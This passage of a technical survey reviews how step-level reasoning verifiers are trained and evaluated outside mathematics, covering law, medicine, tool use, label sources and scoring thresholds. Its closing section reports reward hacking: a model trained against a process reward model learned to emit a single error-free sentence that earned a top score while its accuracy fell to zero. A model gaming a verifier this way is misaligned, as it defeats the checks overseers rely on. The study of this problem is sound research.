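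A fair comparison would vary only the subject matter. The same models would write chains of similar length, with first errors at similar points. The same program would divide the chains into steps, and equally qualified annotators would apply the same written rule. Every detector would get a correctly numbered prompt and a cut-off chosen in the same way. MMLU-Pro includes mathematics questions, so applying the LSR-Ben procedure to them could supply the missing control.

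The loss for verifiers trained on mathematics looks real and large, but its exact size will remain uncertain until someone does this. The 20-point loss for general models is less certain, because strictness, numbering and chain length could each account for part of it.

### Training on the right subjects

Poor transfer is evidently not the whole problem, because a verifier can also do badly on subjects it was trained on. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reports a test on MMLU-Pro-CoT, a set of chains from 14 subjects, including law, health and psychology, with a label on every step. A verifier trained on all the step labels reached a first-error F1 of only 49.5 on held-out chains. Its base model has just 4 billion parameters, so this score is not an upper limit.

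Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They trained several kinds of verifier under one protocol, first on mathematics and then on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. In mathematics, a PRM, which scores every step, beat an ORM of the same type. Across the 14 subjects, the two did about equally well.

Lee and colleagues blame longer chains and unreliable labels. Humans had labelled the steps in their mathematics data, but a Llama model labelled the rest. When they added artificial noise to the step labels in mathematics, the PRM was particularly sensitive to it. But their main test outside mathematics measured how well a verifier picks the right answer from many candidates, which is weak evidence about how well it locates bad steps.

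### Open-domain questions

The clearest separation of logic from other faults is in an older dataset, REVEAL. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, collected 1,226 answers that three language models wrote to general-knowledge questions. Each of the 4,207 steps has separate labels:

- Relevance: does the step help to answer the question?
- Type: does it introduce a fact, draw an inference, or both?
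- Attribution: if it introduces a fact, do passages from Wikipedia support it?
- Logic: if it draws an inference, does the conclusion follow from the question and the earlier steps?

For the logic label, annotators assumed that the stated facts were true. One example gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion still counts as logically correct because it follows from the stated figures. A single "correct" label would not distinguish factual errors from logical ones.

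Of the answers on which annotators largely agreed, 77.3% had a step that the passages did not fully support, while only 18.5% had a logically incorrect step. But some of the unsupported steps were true. Jacovi and colleagues checked 20 of them and found that only 8 were false.

The detectors had the opposite difficulty. The scores are macro-F1.

| Detector | Is the fact supported? | Does the conclusion follow? |
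|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, prompted | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM, prompted | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| T5 classifier trained on NLI data | 88.4 | 47.3 |

Of the four detectors, the NLI classifier was the best at matching a fact with a passage and the worst at judging an inference, where it marked too many steps incorrect. The prompted models made the opposite error and accepted too many bad inferences. All four detectors are long out of date, but the difference between their results on the two tasks is a reason to distrust any score that combines the tasks. Factual errors are more common than bad inferences, so a detector could do well on a mixed benchmark by checking facts.

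Human annotators also found the logic labels hard to assign, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.46. When they couldn't settle on a label for an inference, the most common complications were calculations or units, unclear references, and invalid earlier inferences.

### Medicine

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test in medicine, with 6,500 questions. Each question has a correct reasoning chain and a copy into which language models inserted errors of up to 14 types. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the results. It uses the same main score as PRMBench.

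A reasoning chain can contain an error and still reach the correct answer. One chain contains an invented result for a blood test called AFP and uses it in later steps, yet still arrives at the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma, a type of tumour. In this report's terms, the invented result is an ungrounded premise, but the steps that rely on it may be valid.

| Detector | Score | Bad steps flagged |
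|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75.4 | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 73.7 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 63.6 | 41.5% |
| Best verifier trained on mathematics | 62.7 | 31.7% |
| Verifier trained on MedPRMBench data | 86.6 | 75.7% |

The detector in the last row has an advantage, because the same procedure produced the errors in its training and test data. It still caught only 53% of the steps with a missing prerequisite, compared with 97.5% of those with an altered quantity. Of these error types, missing prerequisites are the closest to a non sequitur. PRMBench showed the same weakness in mathematics, so the weakness doesn't seem to depend on the subject.

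Zheng, Wang and colleagues conclude that verifiers transfer better from medicine to mathematics than the reverse. They write that verifiers trained on mathematics miss most clinical errors, while their medical verifier remains competitive in mathematics, with an F1 of 55.3 on ProcessBench. But on PRMBench the medical verifier catches only 24.7% of bad steps, and it ranks well because the other verifiers also do poorly. The best mathematical verifier catches a larger share of bad steps in medicine.

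The base model also matters. A medical verifier built on Llama instead of Qwen scored slightly higher in medicine (87.2) but only 25.2 on ProcessBench. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from Qwen's existing mathematical ability.

These results also make the 41-point drop on LSR-Ben harder to interpret. None of the nine mathematical verifiers in the comparison scored above 65.5 on PRMBench, and the best one tested in medicine scored 62.7. By this measure, scores fall by about 3 points from mathematics to medicine. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks contain different errors, but both use inserted errors and the same scoring metric. The verifiers were already poor at detecting such errors in mathematics (guessing scores about 50 on PRMBench), so they had little accuracy to lose. A transfer gap measured from ProcessBench would be larger because these verifiers score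 unusually well on it.

A method that needs no labels also did worse in medicine than in mathematics. *EvalQReason* (2026) compares a model's probability distributions at each step with those at the next step and at the final answer. The resulting patterns clearly separated correct from incorrect solutions in mathematics but barely did so in medicine.

Some medical step labels don't cover inference. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) counts a step as wrong only if it asserts something false or unsupported by medical knowledge. This rule suits a detector of non sequiturs because it doesn't treat a valid inference from a false premise as an error in itself. But it also accepts non sequiturs with true conclusions, such as "97 is odd, so 97 is prime".

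### Tool use

When a model uses tools, its steps include searches and commands, and some, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has human labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs in which models used tools. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Steps that depend on an earlier error also get −1 until the model corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

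Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended thinking was the best of 20 models. It labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. The rule about dependent steps partly explains the difference. A detector that notices an error two steps late can still label the rest of the run correctly, but it gets no credit for locating the first error. Two annotators working separately agreed on 89.1% of steps, so people would not score 100% either.

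The labels measure usefulness, not validity. Opening a correct web address that returns an error gets 0, although the model inferred nothing, and breaking a company's policy gets −1 even if the model reasoned well from what it knew. In one run, the model accepts a user's claim without checking it with a tool, which is closer to an ungrounded premise than to a non sequitur. The 65.8% is therefore evidence about finding where a run went wrong, whether or not bad inference was the cause.

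### Subjects with few or no step labels

The MMLU-Pro-CoT chains include a few step labels for law, but these chains answer multiple-choice questions and are very different from a judge's opinion. There seems to be no dataset of policy arguments with validity labels on each step.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) divides moral reasoning into steps and classifies each by the ethical framework it uses. These labels can't identify non sequiturs, since an appeal to consequences can support a conclusion well or badly. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) is more relevant. The 13 models it tested nearly always gave justifications in the language of the most advanced stages of moral development, but some chose actions that didn't match their justifications. A decision that doesn't follow from the stated reasons is a non sequitur in the broad sense, but the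 study did not mark the step where the reasoning and the decision diverged.

Forecasting has a similar gap. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for research on how to score a forecaster's reasoning, and proposes asking experts to compare pairs of arguments. These comparisons would rank whole arguments but would not locate a bad step.

A result in *TimeOmni-o1* (2026) suggests that even whole arguments are hard to judge outside mathematics. GPT-5.4 rated, from 1 to 5, how well a model's reasoning about a series of measurements supported its output. As a control, it also rated how well the same reasoning supported the output for a different, randomly chosen case. On questions about what a series shows, the real outputs averaged 4.72 and the random ones 1.45. On forecasts, the averages were 3.26 and 2.53. Either the reasoning gave the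 forecasts little specific support, or GPT-5.4 had trouble recognising that support.

Simulations could provide some of the missing labels. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), models predict what will happen in simulated worlds, so a program can check both their intermediate and final forecasts. Between 4.7% and 9.5% of predictions beat a reference score on the final answer but not on the intermediate states. This check finds false intermediate claims but doesn't test whether each claim follows from the ones before it.

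In forecasting, one of those two faults occurs without the other more often than in mathematics. A forecaster can have good reasons to give an event an 80% chance, and it will still fail to happen one time in five. A bad argument can also predict the right winner. Labels based on outcomes would mark the good argument as wrong in those cases and the bad one as right, so people who don't know the outcome have to judge whether the arguments are valid.

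## Training step verifiers for other domains

Checking by hand whether each step follows is expensive, and in law or medicine it takes specialists. Several groups have therefore looked for cheaper step labels to train process reward models (PRMs) for subjects other than mathematics. Some labels come from a larger language model that is given the right answer. Others come from a theorem prover or planning program, which needs no answer key but works only on formal problems.

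### VersaPRM

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, began by measuring how much mathematical verifiers help elsewhere. They used about 150 questions per subject from MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test that also supplied LSR-Ben's science questions, and had Llama 3.1 8B write many chains for each. Each chain voted for its own answer, and its lowest step score was the weight of its vote. If r_(i,t) is the score of step t in chain i, the total for answer a is

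V(a) = Σ_i min_t r_(i,t), summed over the chains i that give answer a

Suppose three chains answer H, with lowest scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two answer G, with 0.9 and 0.8. An ordinary majority vote picks H, but the weighted vote picks G by 1.7 to 0.7.

The table shows results with 16 chains per question. The Qwen verifier here is one trained on the human labels of PRM800K.

| Subject | Right answers, majority vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with the Qwen verifier |
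|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.34 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |

To do better, Zeng and colleagues built a training set from other MMLU-Pro questions:

1. They took up to 500 questions from each of the 14 subjects.
2. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 chains per question, of which 84,098 were usable.
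3. The larger Llama 3.1 70B read each chain along with the question and the reference answer, and looked for the first bad step.
4. A program labelled the steps before it as correct and the bad step as incorrect, and discarded the rest. If the model found no bad step, every step counted as correct.
5. They fine-tuned a verifier on these labels, starting from a Llama model that had already learned from PRM800K.

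On law questions, weighted voting with the resulting verifier, VersaPRM, beat majority voting by 7.9 points. The law test has only 145 questions, so this is a difference of about 11 questions. In the same comparison, the Qwen verifier's gain was 1.3 points instead of 0.35, probably because this comparison used more chains per question.

To test whether VersaPRM's gains came only from training on questions in the MMLU-Pro format, Zeng and colleagues trained one verifier on the mathematics part of their data and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects. The second verifier did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the variety of subjects matters too.

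### Labels without a reference answer

Zeng and colleagues checked the labels by hand on 30 questions, reading one chain per question that the labelling model had passed and two in which it had found an error. They agreed with the model on 83% of the passed chains and 70% of the others, and estimated that about 75% of the chains in the dataset have correct labels. Because they checked only 90 chains, the true figure could easily be 9 points higher or lower. They estimated that PRM800K's human labels are around 80% accurate.

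They then removed the reference answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the labelling prompt. Agreement on the passed chains fell from 83% to 7%, while agreement on the others fell from 70% to 62%. The researchers had approved 25 of the 30 passed chains, and the model now agreed with them on 2 of the 30, so it must have found fault with at least 23 good chains.

The test removed the definitions and the answer together, so it doesn't show how much of the collapse came from losing the answer. Without definitions, the model may have applied a harsher standard. A useful follow-up would remove only the answer and replace Llama 3.1 70B, which dates from 2024, with a current model.

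Still, the result suggests that the same procedure might label most good reasoning as bad in subjects that have no reference answers, such as policy analysis or disputed points of law. A verifier trained on those labels would learn to raise false alarms. A stronger labelling model should do better, but the LSR-Ben results suggest that it would still make many mistakes without reference answers.

Reference answers also bias the labels. If a chain's answer is wrong, the reference reveals that there is an error somewhere, and the model only has to find it. If the answer is right, nothing signals an error, and the model may accept a step such as "97 is odd, so 97 is prime". The prompt adds to this bias by listing contradiction with the reference answer as one sign of a bad step. Other signs are factual errors, irrelevance and being hard to verify, so even perfect labels would not distinguish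 non sequiturs from other bad steps.

Zeng and colleagues had the larger Llama model insert 73,829 errors of five types into correct chains. They called one type "non-sequitur" but defined it as information irrelevant to the question, which is a different fault from a conclusion that doesn't follow. Training on the inserted errors brought no significant improvement.

### Coherence between steps

*ContextPRM* (2025) starts from the same chains but changes both what the verifier reads and what the labels mean. For each step s_i, ContextPRM reads not the whole chain so far but only

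question + s_(i−1) + s_i

The label records whether the move from one step to the next is coherent. GPT-4o-mini relabelled all 84,098 chains under this rule. It found an error in 25% of the chains that had none under the old labels, and in 57% of the others it found an error earlier than the one originally marked. The paper presents these changes as refinements. Zeng and colleagues' hand check suggests that about 17% of the chains originally labelled error-free contained an error, so many of the new error labels may be correct, but GPT-4o-mini may also have been too strict.

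In the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, which include law, history and philosophy, ContextPRM's weighted vote beat the majority vote by 6.5 points on average. VersaPRM gained 2.2 points and the mathematical verifiers about 0.5. In mathematics, ContextPRM did 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM. Changing only the input or only the labels improved VersaPRM's results outside mathematics by about one point, while changing both improved them by 4.3, so GPT-4o-mini's labels alone don't explain the gain.

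Coherence is in one respect closer to "follows from" than correctness is, because a verifier given two neighbouring steps has to judge the connection between them. But a step's premises are often further back than the step before it. Suppose the museum chain, after concluding that Ana cannot have lunch at the café, added "So the museum and the café are both closed today". This step repeats lines 3 and 4, but ContextPRM would compare it only with the line about lunch and might well flag it.

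The labels also mix several faults. GPT-4o-mini had to mark a step as bad if it contained a non sequitur, a contradiction, a factual error, a misreading of the question or an irrelevant remark. In one of the paper's examples, a chain states that biotin is crucial for breaking down fatty acids, then concludes that biotin is the vitamin the question asks for, when the right answer is riboflavin. ContextPRM correctly gave the first claim 0.01 and the conclusion 1.00, while VersaPRM passed both. The error ContextPRM caught was a false premise rather than a non sequitur.

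A law example is closer to a non sequitur. Three friends get into a fight with a sports fan. One punches him, and one of the three hits him with a bottle, but he doesn't know which one. The chain's conclusion is that the fan cannot recover damages for the head injury from the man who punched him, because he cannot prove that the same man used the bottle. This doesn't follow, because people who act together can each be liable for the harm. ContextPRM gave the conclusion a score of 0.49, just below a cut-off of 0.5, and VersaPRM gave it 0.89.

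The paper counts this as a failure for ContextPRM because the label puts the error one step earlier, at the claim about what the fan can prove. But that claim is true, and ContextPRM seems to have flagged the right step. This example and the one about biotin don't show how often ContextPRM locates the first error, and the paper doesn't test that.

Training on data from psychology, philosophy or health alone raised accuracy across subjects by 2.9 to 3.6 points, compared with 1.7 for physics and 1.2 for history. The paper attributes this difference to the first three subjects depending more on logic and the other two more on knowledge. That explanation is hard to accept for health and physics, and the paper gives no independent measure of how much logic a subject needs.

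### Labels from provers

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, avoid both answer keys and human labels. In their method, FoVer, a language model solves a problem in formal notation and a program checks each step. Because the steps are already formal, nothing can go wrong in translation. Their example has the premises A → B, B → C and A, and the solver has to show C:

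- Step 1: from A → B and A, conclude B.
- Step 2: from A → B and B, conclude C.

The solver Z3 confirms step 1, since its premises contradict ¬B. For step 2, it finds a case where the premises hold but the conclusion fails, with A and B true and C false. FoVer therefore labels step 2 incorrect, even though C follows from the problem as a whole, which is all that MATP would test. FoVer's labels match the definition of a valid step more closely than any other training labels described so far.

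The training set has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Half of all the steps come from logic problems checked by the program Z3, and the other half come from formal proofs about grade-school mathematics checked by another program, Isabelle. Kamoi and colleagues then tested the trained verifiers on ordinary prose. The first row shows how often a randomly chosen good step scored higher than a randomly chosen bad one. The other rows show how often the verifier picked a right answer from seven solutions.

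| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Good steps against bad, ProcessBench | 67.4 → 77.3 | 75.9 → 85.8 |
| Logic problems | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Natural language inference | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics | 56.8 → 54.8 | 58.0 → 60.4 |
| Schedules, object tracking and word sorting | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |

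The clearest improvement is in the first row, which covers only mathematics. The other gains are uneven, and each dataset has at most 250 questions, so a two-point difference on one dataset is about five questions. Sun and colleagues found that FoVer's Qwen verifier averages only 23.5 on LSR-Ben.

Formal training can also make a verifier too strict. In one solution, a step rounded 5.444... to 5.44, which didn't affect the answer. The untrained Llama model scored the step 1.00, and the FoVer version scored it 0.68. The FoVer version is probably also too strict about unstated premises. Every step in its training data has to list all its premises, so the data contains no good steps that leave one out, such as "Robins are birds, so they have feathers".

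### Labels from planning problems

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, use puzzles in which each step is an action, such as stacking blocks, running a lift or pushing boxes through a maze. The rules state what must be true before each action and what changes after it. At each point a program picks several random actions, and a planner that always finds the shortest solution grades them:

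| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Not allowed in the current state | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Has to be undone later | 0.5 |
| Allowed, but not on a shortest path | 0.75 |
| On a shortest path | 1 |

Templates then turn the actions into English sentences. The result is almost a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems.

Only the lowest score resembles a verdict of "invalid". Picking up a block with another on top of it breaks a rule because a required condition is unmet, much as a bad inference lacks a premise it needs. The scores from 0.25 to 0.75 measure usefulness, so a valid but unhelpful step gets less than the full score.

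This method's paper tests it directly outside mathematics, unlike the papers for the methods above. The test uses MR-Ben, a set of reasoning chains from several subjects in which the verifier has to find the first error. The table gives first-error F1 for three verifiers before and after adding the planning data.

| Subject | Qwen, PRM800K | Llama, PRM800K | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
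| Mathematics | 47.5 → 53.6 | 39.3 → 44.4 | 55.5 → 56.1 |
| Biology | 21.9 → 27.1 | 25.0 → 36.6 | 22.8 → 29.6 |
| Physics | 40.0 → 45.0 | 30.7 → 42.1 | 36.4 → 36.2 |
| Medicine | 23.9 → 30.0 | 24.0 → 35.5 | 23.5 → 26.7 |
| Chemistry | 29.7 → 37.6 | 27.3 → 36.4 | 39.5 → 42.7 |
| Logic | 22.4 → 27.6 | 22.4 → 28.1 | 19.0 → 24.0 |
| Average without mathematics | 27.6 → 33.5 | 25.9 → 35.7 | 28.2 → 31.8 |

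Scores rose in 17 of the 18 comparisons, although the planning data contains no biology, physics or medicine. Some of the gain may come from having much more training data. A verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels improved most, from 4.6 to 18.4 outside mathematics, but its starting score was very low.

Pisano and Navigli also read 100 verdicts and found that the planning data mainly helped with errors in setting up a problem, such as an unjustified assumption or constraint. They suggest that learning to check an action's preconditions carries over to checking what a reasoning step assumes. That would be the right skill for finding non sequiturs, but the scores on logic, the subject most like this task, are still below 30. On LSR-Ben, VersaPRM, FoVer and the planning-trained verifier all score below the best mathematical verifier, though that model is about ten times their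 size.

### Whole chains or single steps

All of this work assumes that a verifier should score steps. Lee and colleagues tested that assumption by training four kinds of verifier on VersaPRM's chains, using the same base model for each:

| | Learns from the final answer | Learns from step labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a score at once | Scoring ORM | Scoring PRM |
| Writes out a check first | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |

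To train the generative verifiers, the researchers had another model write example checks and kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. They tested the verifiers on choosing the best answer from many reasoning chains written by five different models.

In mathematics, the scoring PRM beat the scoring ORM, and the generative verifiers beat both. Across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, the generative ORM did best overall, the two scoring verifiers performed about equally, and the generative PRM did worst. The ranking was the same with two other base models. The generative ORM also did best on graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exams, both generative verifiers clearly beat both scoring verifiers, and the generative ORM matched or beat the generative PRM.

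Lee and colleagues' first explanation is that errors build up with length. If a chain's score is the product of its step scores, its logarithm is a sum with one term per step. When the errors in those terms are independent and each has variance σ², the error over T steps has variance

T × σ²

so it grows in proportion to the length. Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for PRMs, provided that the errors of nearby steps are not too strongly correlated. For ORMs, they prove a limit that doesn't depend on length. That second proof assumes a limit on the variance of the ORM's error, so a lot depends on whether long chains really are no harder to judge as a whole.

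The evidence for this is mixed. The PRMs' accuracy fell more than the ORMs' as chains got longer. Lee and colleagues also correlated each subject's average chain length with how much the verifier improved on a majority vote. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the scoring PRM, 0.32 for the scoring ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. If each figure comes from 14 subjects, only the first is statistically significant.

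They also point to chains that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, which make up 15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench. PRMs do especially badly on these because they reject a chain at its first mistake, even if the writer recovers. This is a fault when PRMs are used to pick answers, but it is the correct behaviour for detecting non sequiturs.

An ORM might pass such chains based on the answer alone. To test this, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other chains, and the ORMs' accuracy fell sharply. The ORMs therefore do use the steps, although detecting that the steps don't belong together would be enough to cause the drop.

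The other explanation is noisy step labels. An ORM learns from the answer key, which is nearly always right, while the PRMs learned from VersaPRM's labels, about a quarter of which are wrong. In mathematics, the scoring PRM was sensitive to artificial noise, which fits this explanation, but the generative PRM was robust to the same noise. Lee and colleagues therefore attribute the generative PRM's poor results across the 14 subjects to the filter on its training data.

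To pass the filter, a written check has to match the label of every step up to the first error. If each match has an independent 95% chance, a 5-step check passes 77% of the time and a 20-step check only 36%. The generative PRM therefore trained mostly on short chains. Lee and colleagues tried better labels and a looser filter. More checks passed, but the mismatch in length hardly shrank and accuracy didn't improve, so this explanation is still largely untested.

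The comparison shows that step labels of this quality are a poor basis for choosing answers. The ORMs had cleaner labels, so it doesn't show that judging whole chains is better in principle. A generative ORM is also slower, taking about 0.057 seconds per chain compared with 0.0005 for a scoring verifier. It returns no step number, and although its written check may mention a bad step, its training rewards only a correct verdict on the answer.

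### Better answers are indirect evidence

Most of these results measure how often answers are right, but among the seven PRMs that Song and colleagues compared, how well a model chose answers was almost unrelated to how well it found bad steps. In the law example, a verifier that had only learned the rules of joint liability would favour chains ending in the right option, even if their reasoning was bad. Kamoi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing answers measures verification only indirectly.

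The connection between correct steps and correct answers is even weaker in long chains. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), most wrong steps in reasoning models' chains play no part in deriving the final answer. Even a perfect detector of wrong steps would therefore be mediocre at predicting whether the answer is correct.

| Method | Choosing or improving answers outside mathematics | Finding wrong steps |
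|---|---|---|
| VersaPRM | Yes | Only later, on LSR-Ben |
| ContextPRM | Yes | No |
| FoVer | Yes | Mathematics, and later LSR-Ben |
| Planning data | No | Mathematics and MR-Ben, and later LSR-Ben |
| Lee and colleagues' four verifiers | Yes | No |
| SAFE | Yes | No |

*SAFE*, in the last row, checks each step while a model answers a question from several passages. It shows how labels can come from evidence instead of an answer key alone. A program first tests whether the passages support a complete path to the answer, and it rejected between 3% and 14% of the questions in three popular datasets. Adding 5,300 examples from rejected questions to the verifier's training data lowered the final accuracy by 2.6 points. This result supports Lee and colleagues' point about noisy labels, using real rather than artificial noise.

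With the verifier's help, five models answered 85.6% of questions correctly on average, up from 76.7% without checking. When the models checked their own steps, accuracy fell to 75.2%. But much of the gain seems to come from the verifier's advice on what to do next. For one Llama model, accuracy was 77.9% with the diagnosis alone and 85.4% with the advice alone, the same as with both.

Few of the faults SAFE's verifier flagged were probably non sequiturs, since 64% were problems with the course of the reasoning, such as repetition or wandering off topic. Leaving logical errors out of the verifier's training data lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.3 points, while leaving out claims that the passages don't support lowered it by 1.8 to 2.6 points.

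## From step verdicts to a judgement of the whole chain

Most detectors judge individual steps, but people usually have to act on whole chains, by trusting an answer, discarding a training example or deciding what to read. Turning step scores into one decision requires a rule for combining them and a threshold, and changing either can change the decision even when the step scores stay the same.

### Four ways to combine step scores

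Zeng and colleagues define three rules, which score a chain by its lowest step score, its last step score or the average of its step scores. Another common rule multiplies the step scores. Suppose two models each write five steps about whether Ana can have lunch at the café. Chain A has one weak step, the inference from the museum to the café. In Chain B, every step before the last is somewhat doubtful. The scores in this example are invented.

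| Chain | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Average | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Chain B scores higher on the minimum and the last step, while chain A scores higher on the product and the average. If each score is the probability that a step is good, and the steps are independent, the product is the probability that the whole chain is good. B is then more likely to contain a bad step, although none of its steps scores below 0.5.

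Averaging step scores is a poor way to detect non sequiturs, because many high scores can outweigh one low score. A chain with 49 steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 still averages 0.93. Multiplying the scores penalizes long chains even when every step scores well, since 50 steps at 0.98 give a product of only 0.36.

The right rule also depends on what the scores mean. Zhang and colleagues found that for PRMs trained on human or model judgments of each step, the product and the minimum were better for choosing answers, while for PRMs trained on continuation labels, the last score was better. Each continuation score already estimates the chance of reaching a correct final answer, so multiplying several of them counts the same uncertainty more than once. Many PRMs also tend to give their lowest score to the final step, so even the minimum is often a judgment of the answer.

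The rule for combining step scores may matter little when the goal is to choose an answer. In the comparisons from *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, the last step's score and the product of all the step scores gave average accuracies within about one point of each other. The rule matters more for finding non sequiturs, because one bad step makes a chain unsound however good the others are.

### How false alarms add up

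As in the LSR-Ben calculation, a sound chain of n steps passes with probability (1 − f)^n, where f is the detector's false alarm rate per step. If f is 2%, the detector flags at least one step in 25% of sound 14-step chains and 64% of sound 50-step chains. Flagging fewer than 5% of sound 50-step chains requires a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per step. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* calculates that a checker with that rate passes 94% of correct 60-step proofs. At 2%, it would pass 30%.

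Precision also falls when flawed chains are rare. If π is the share of chains that are flawed, d the share of flawed chains that get a flag and a the share of sound chains that get one, then

share of flagged chains that are flawed = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

The table assumes that each flawed chain has one bad step, which the detector catches 80% of the time, and that f is 2%.

| Flawed chains in the collection | Flagged 14-step chains that are flawed | Flagged 50-step chains that are flawed |
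|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 7% |
| 20% | 46% | 27% |
| 50% | 77% | 59% |

A test set with equal numbers of good and bad chains therefore makes a detector look far more useful than it would be on the output of a model that rarely errs. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, report a real case. They had DeepSeek R1 look for clearly illogical steps in its own 172 correct solutions to competition problems. It flagged 36 solutions, including the only two with a confirmed fault, so about 6% of its flags were right. (The researchers read only solutions that another model had already flagged, so a few of the other 34 may have real faults too.)

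These calculations assume independent errors, but false alarms tend to cluster. A detector may flag every step in an unfamiliar notation, or flag one step wrongly and then flag everything that relies on it. Suppose the overall false alarm rate is still 2%, but all the false alarms fall in a tenth of the chains, where the detector flags 20% of good steps. Then only about 10% of sound 50-step chains get a flag, rather than 64%. Clustering therefore makes a flagged chain more likely to be flawed. But ten flags on one chain may have a single cause, so they shouldn't count as ten pieces of evidence.

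### Thresholds for different uses

If q is the probability that a step is bad, flagging it costs (1 − q) × C_alarm on average, and passing it costs q × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

q > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a false alarm wastes 2 minutes and a miss wastes 38, flagging every step with more than a 5% chance of being bad wastes the least time on average. This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. Researchers often choose the cut-off differently. For three verifiers, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the value with the highest F1 on one problem set, which is reasonable for ranking verifiers but doesn't reflect how bad each kind of error is for a particular user.

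A detector that filters training data can be strict, because a model can usually generate a replacement for a wrongly discarded chain, whereas a non sequitur that gets through trains the model on a bad inference. False alarms still do some harm. They fall mostly on long or unusual chains, so the model trains on a larger share of short, conventional ones.

How many false alarms a reader will tolerate depends on whether they had already decided to study the chain. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that marks suspect sentences for someone diagnosing a long chain. On 13 chains from DeltaBench, it found 80% of the bad sentences, but only 31% of its flags were right. With a simpler prompt, the same model, GPT-5, found 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. The paper argues that the first result is better because a missed error sends the reader back through the whole chain,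 while a false alarm adds one sentence to a short list. That argument is weaker for a system that monitors thousands of chains nobody planned to read, where a low threshold can produce so many false alarms that people stop responding.

If a program acts on flags by rewriting steps, false alarms can damage good work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models this with the probability p that a step is good, the chance c of catching a bad step, the chance r of repairing it once caught, the false alarm rate f and the chance b that a needless correction breaks a good step. Checking helps only if

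(1 − p)cr > pfb

If each step is correct with probability p = 0.95, a ten-step task succeeds 60% of the time without checking. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong steps (c = 0.8), and revision fixes half of the wrong steps it catches (r = 0.5) but breaks 30% of the correct steps it wrongly flags (b = 0.3). If the checker wrongly flags 2% of correct steps (f = 0.02), checking raises the success rate to 70%, but if it wrongly flags 10%, checking lowers the rate to 55%. The paper hasn't tested its prediction that checking matters most on long chains.

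In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a detector that caught 82% of wrong claims about molecular formulas helped cut the error rate from 22% to about 4%. For formation energies, only 28% of one detector's flags were right, so most of its corrections would have targeted claims that were already correct.

### Training a model against a verifier

Using a verifier as a reward tests it harder, because training reinforces any text that scores well, including text that exploits the verifier's mistakes. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small Qwen model on competition problems with PRM scores as its only reward. With a Skywork PRM, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned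 to write only a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so a verifier that checks only for errors has nothing to penalise.

To see what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, researchers had another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording cut it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. Rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores of two PRMs, so a test on ordinary text would have missed this weakness. The trained model had only 1.5 billion parameters and could hardly solve these problems before training, so the effect may be smaller in a stronger model.

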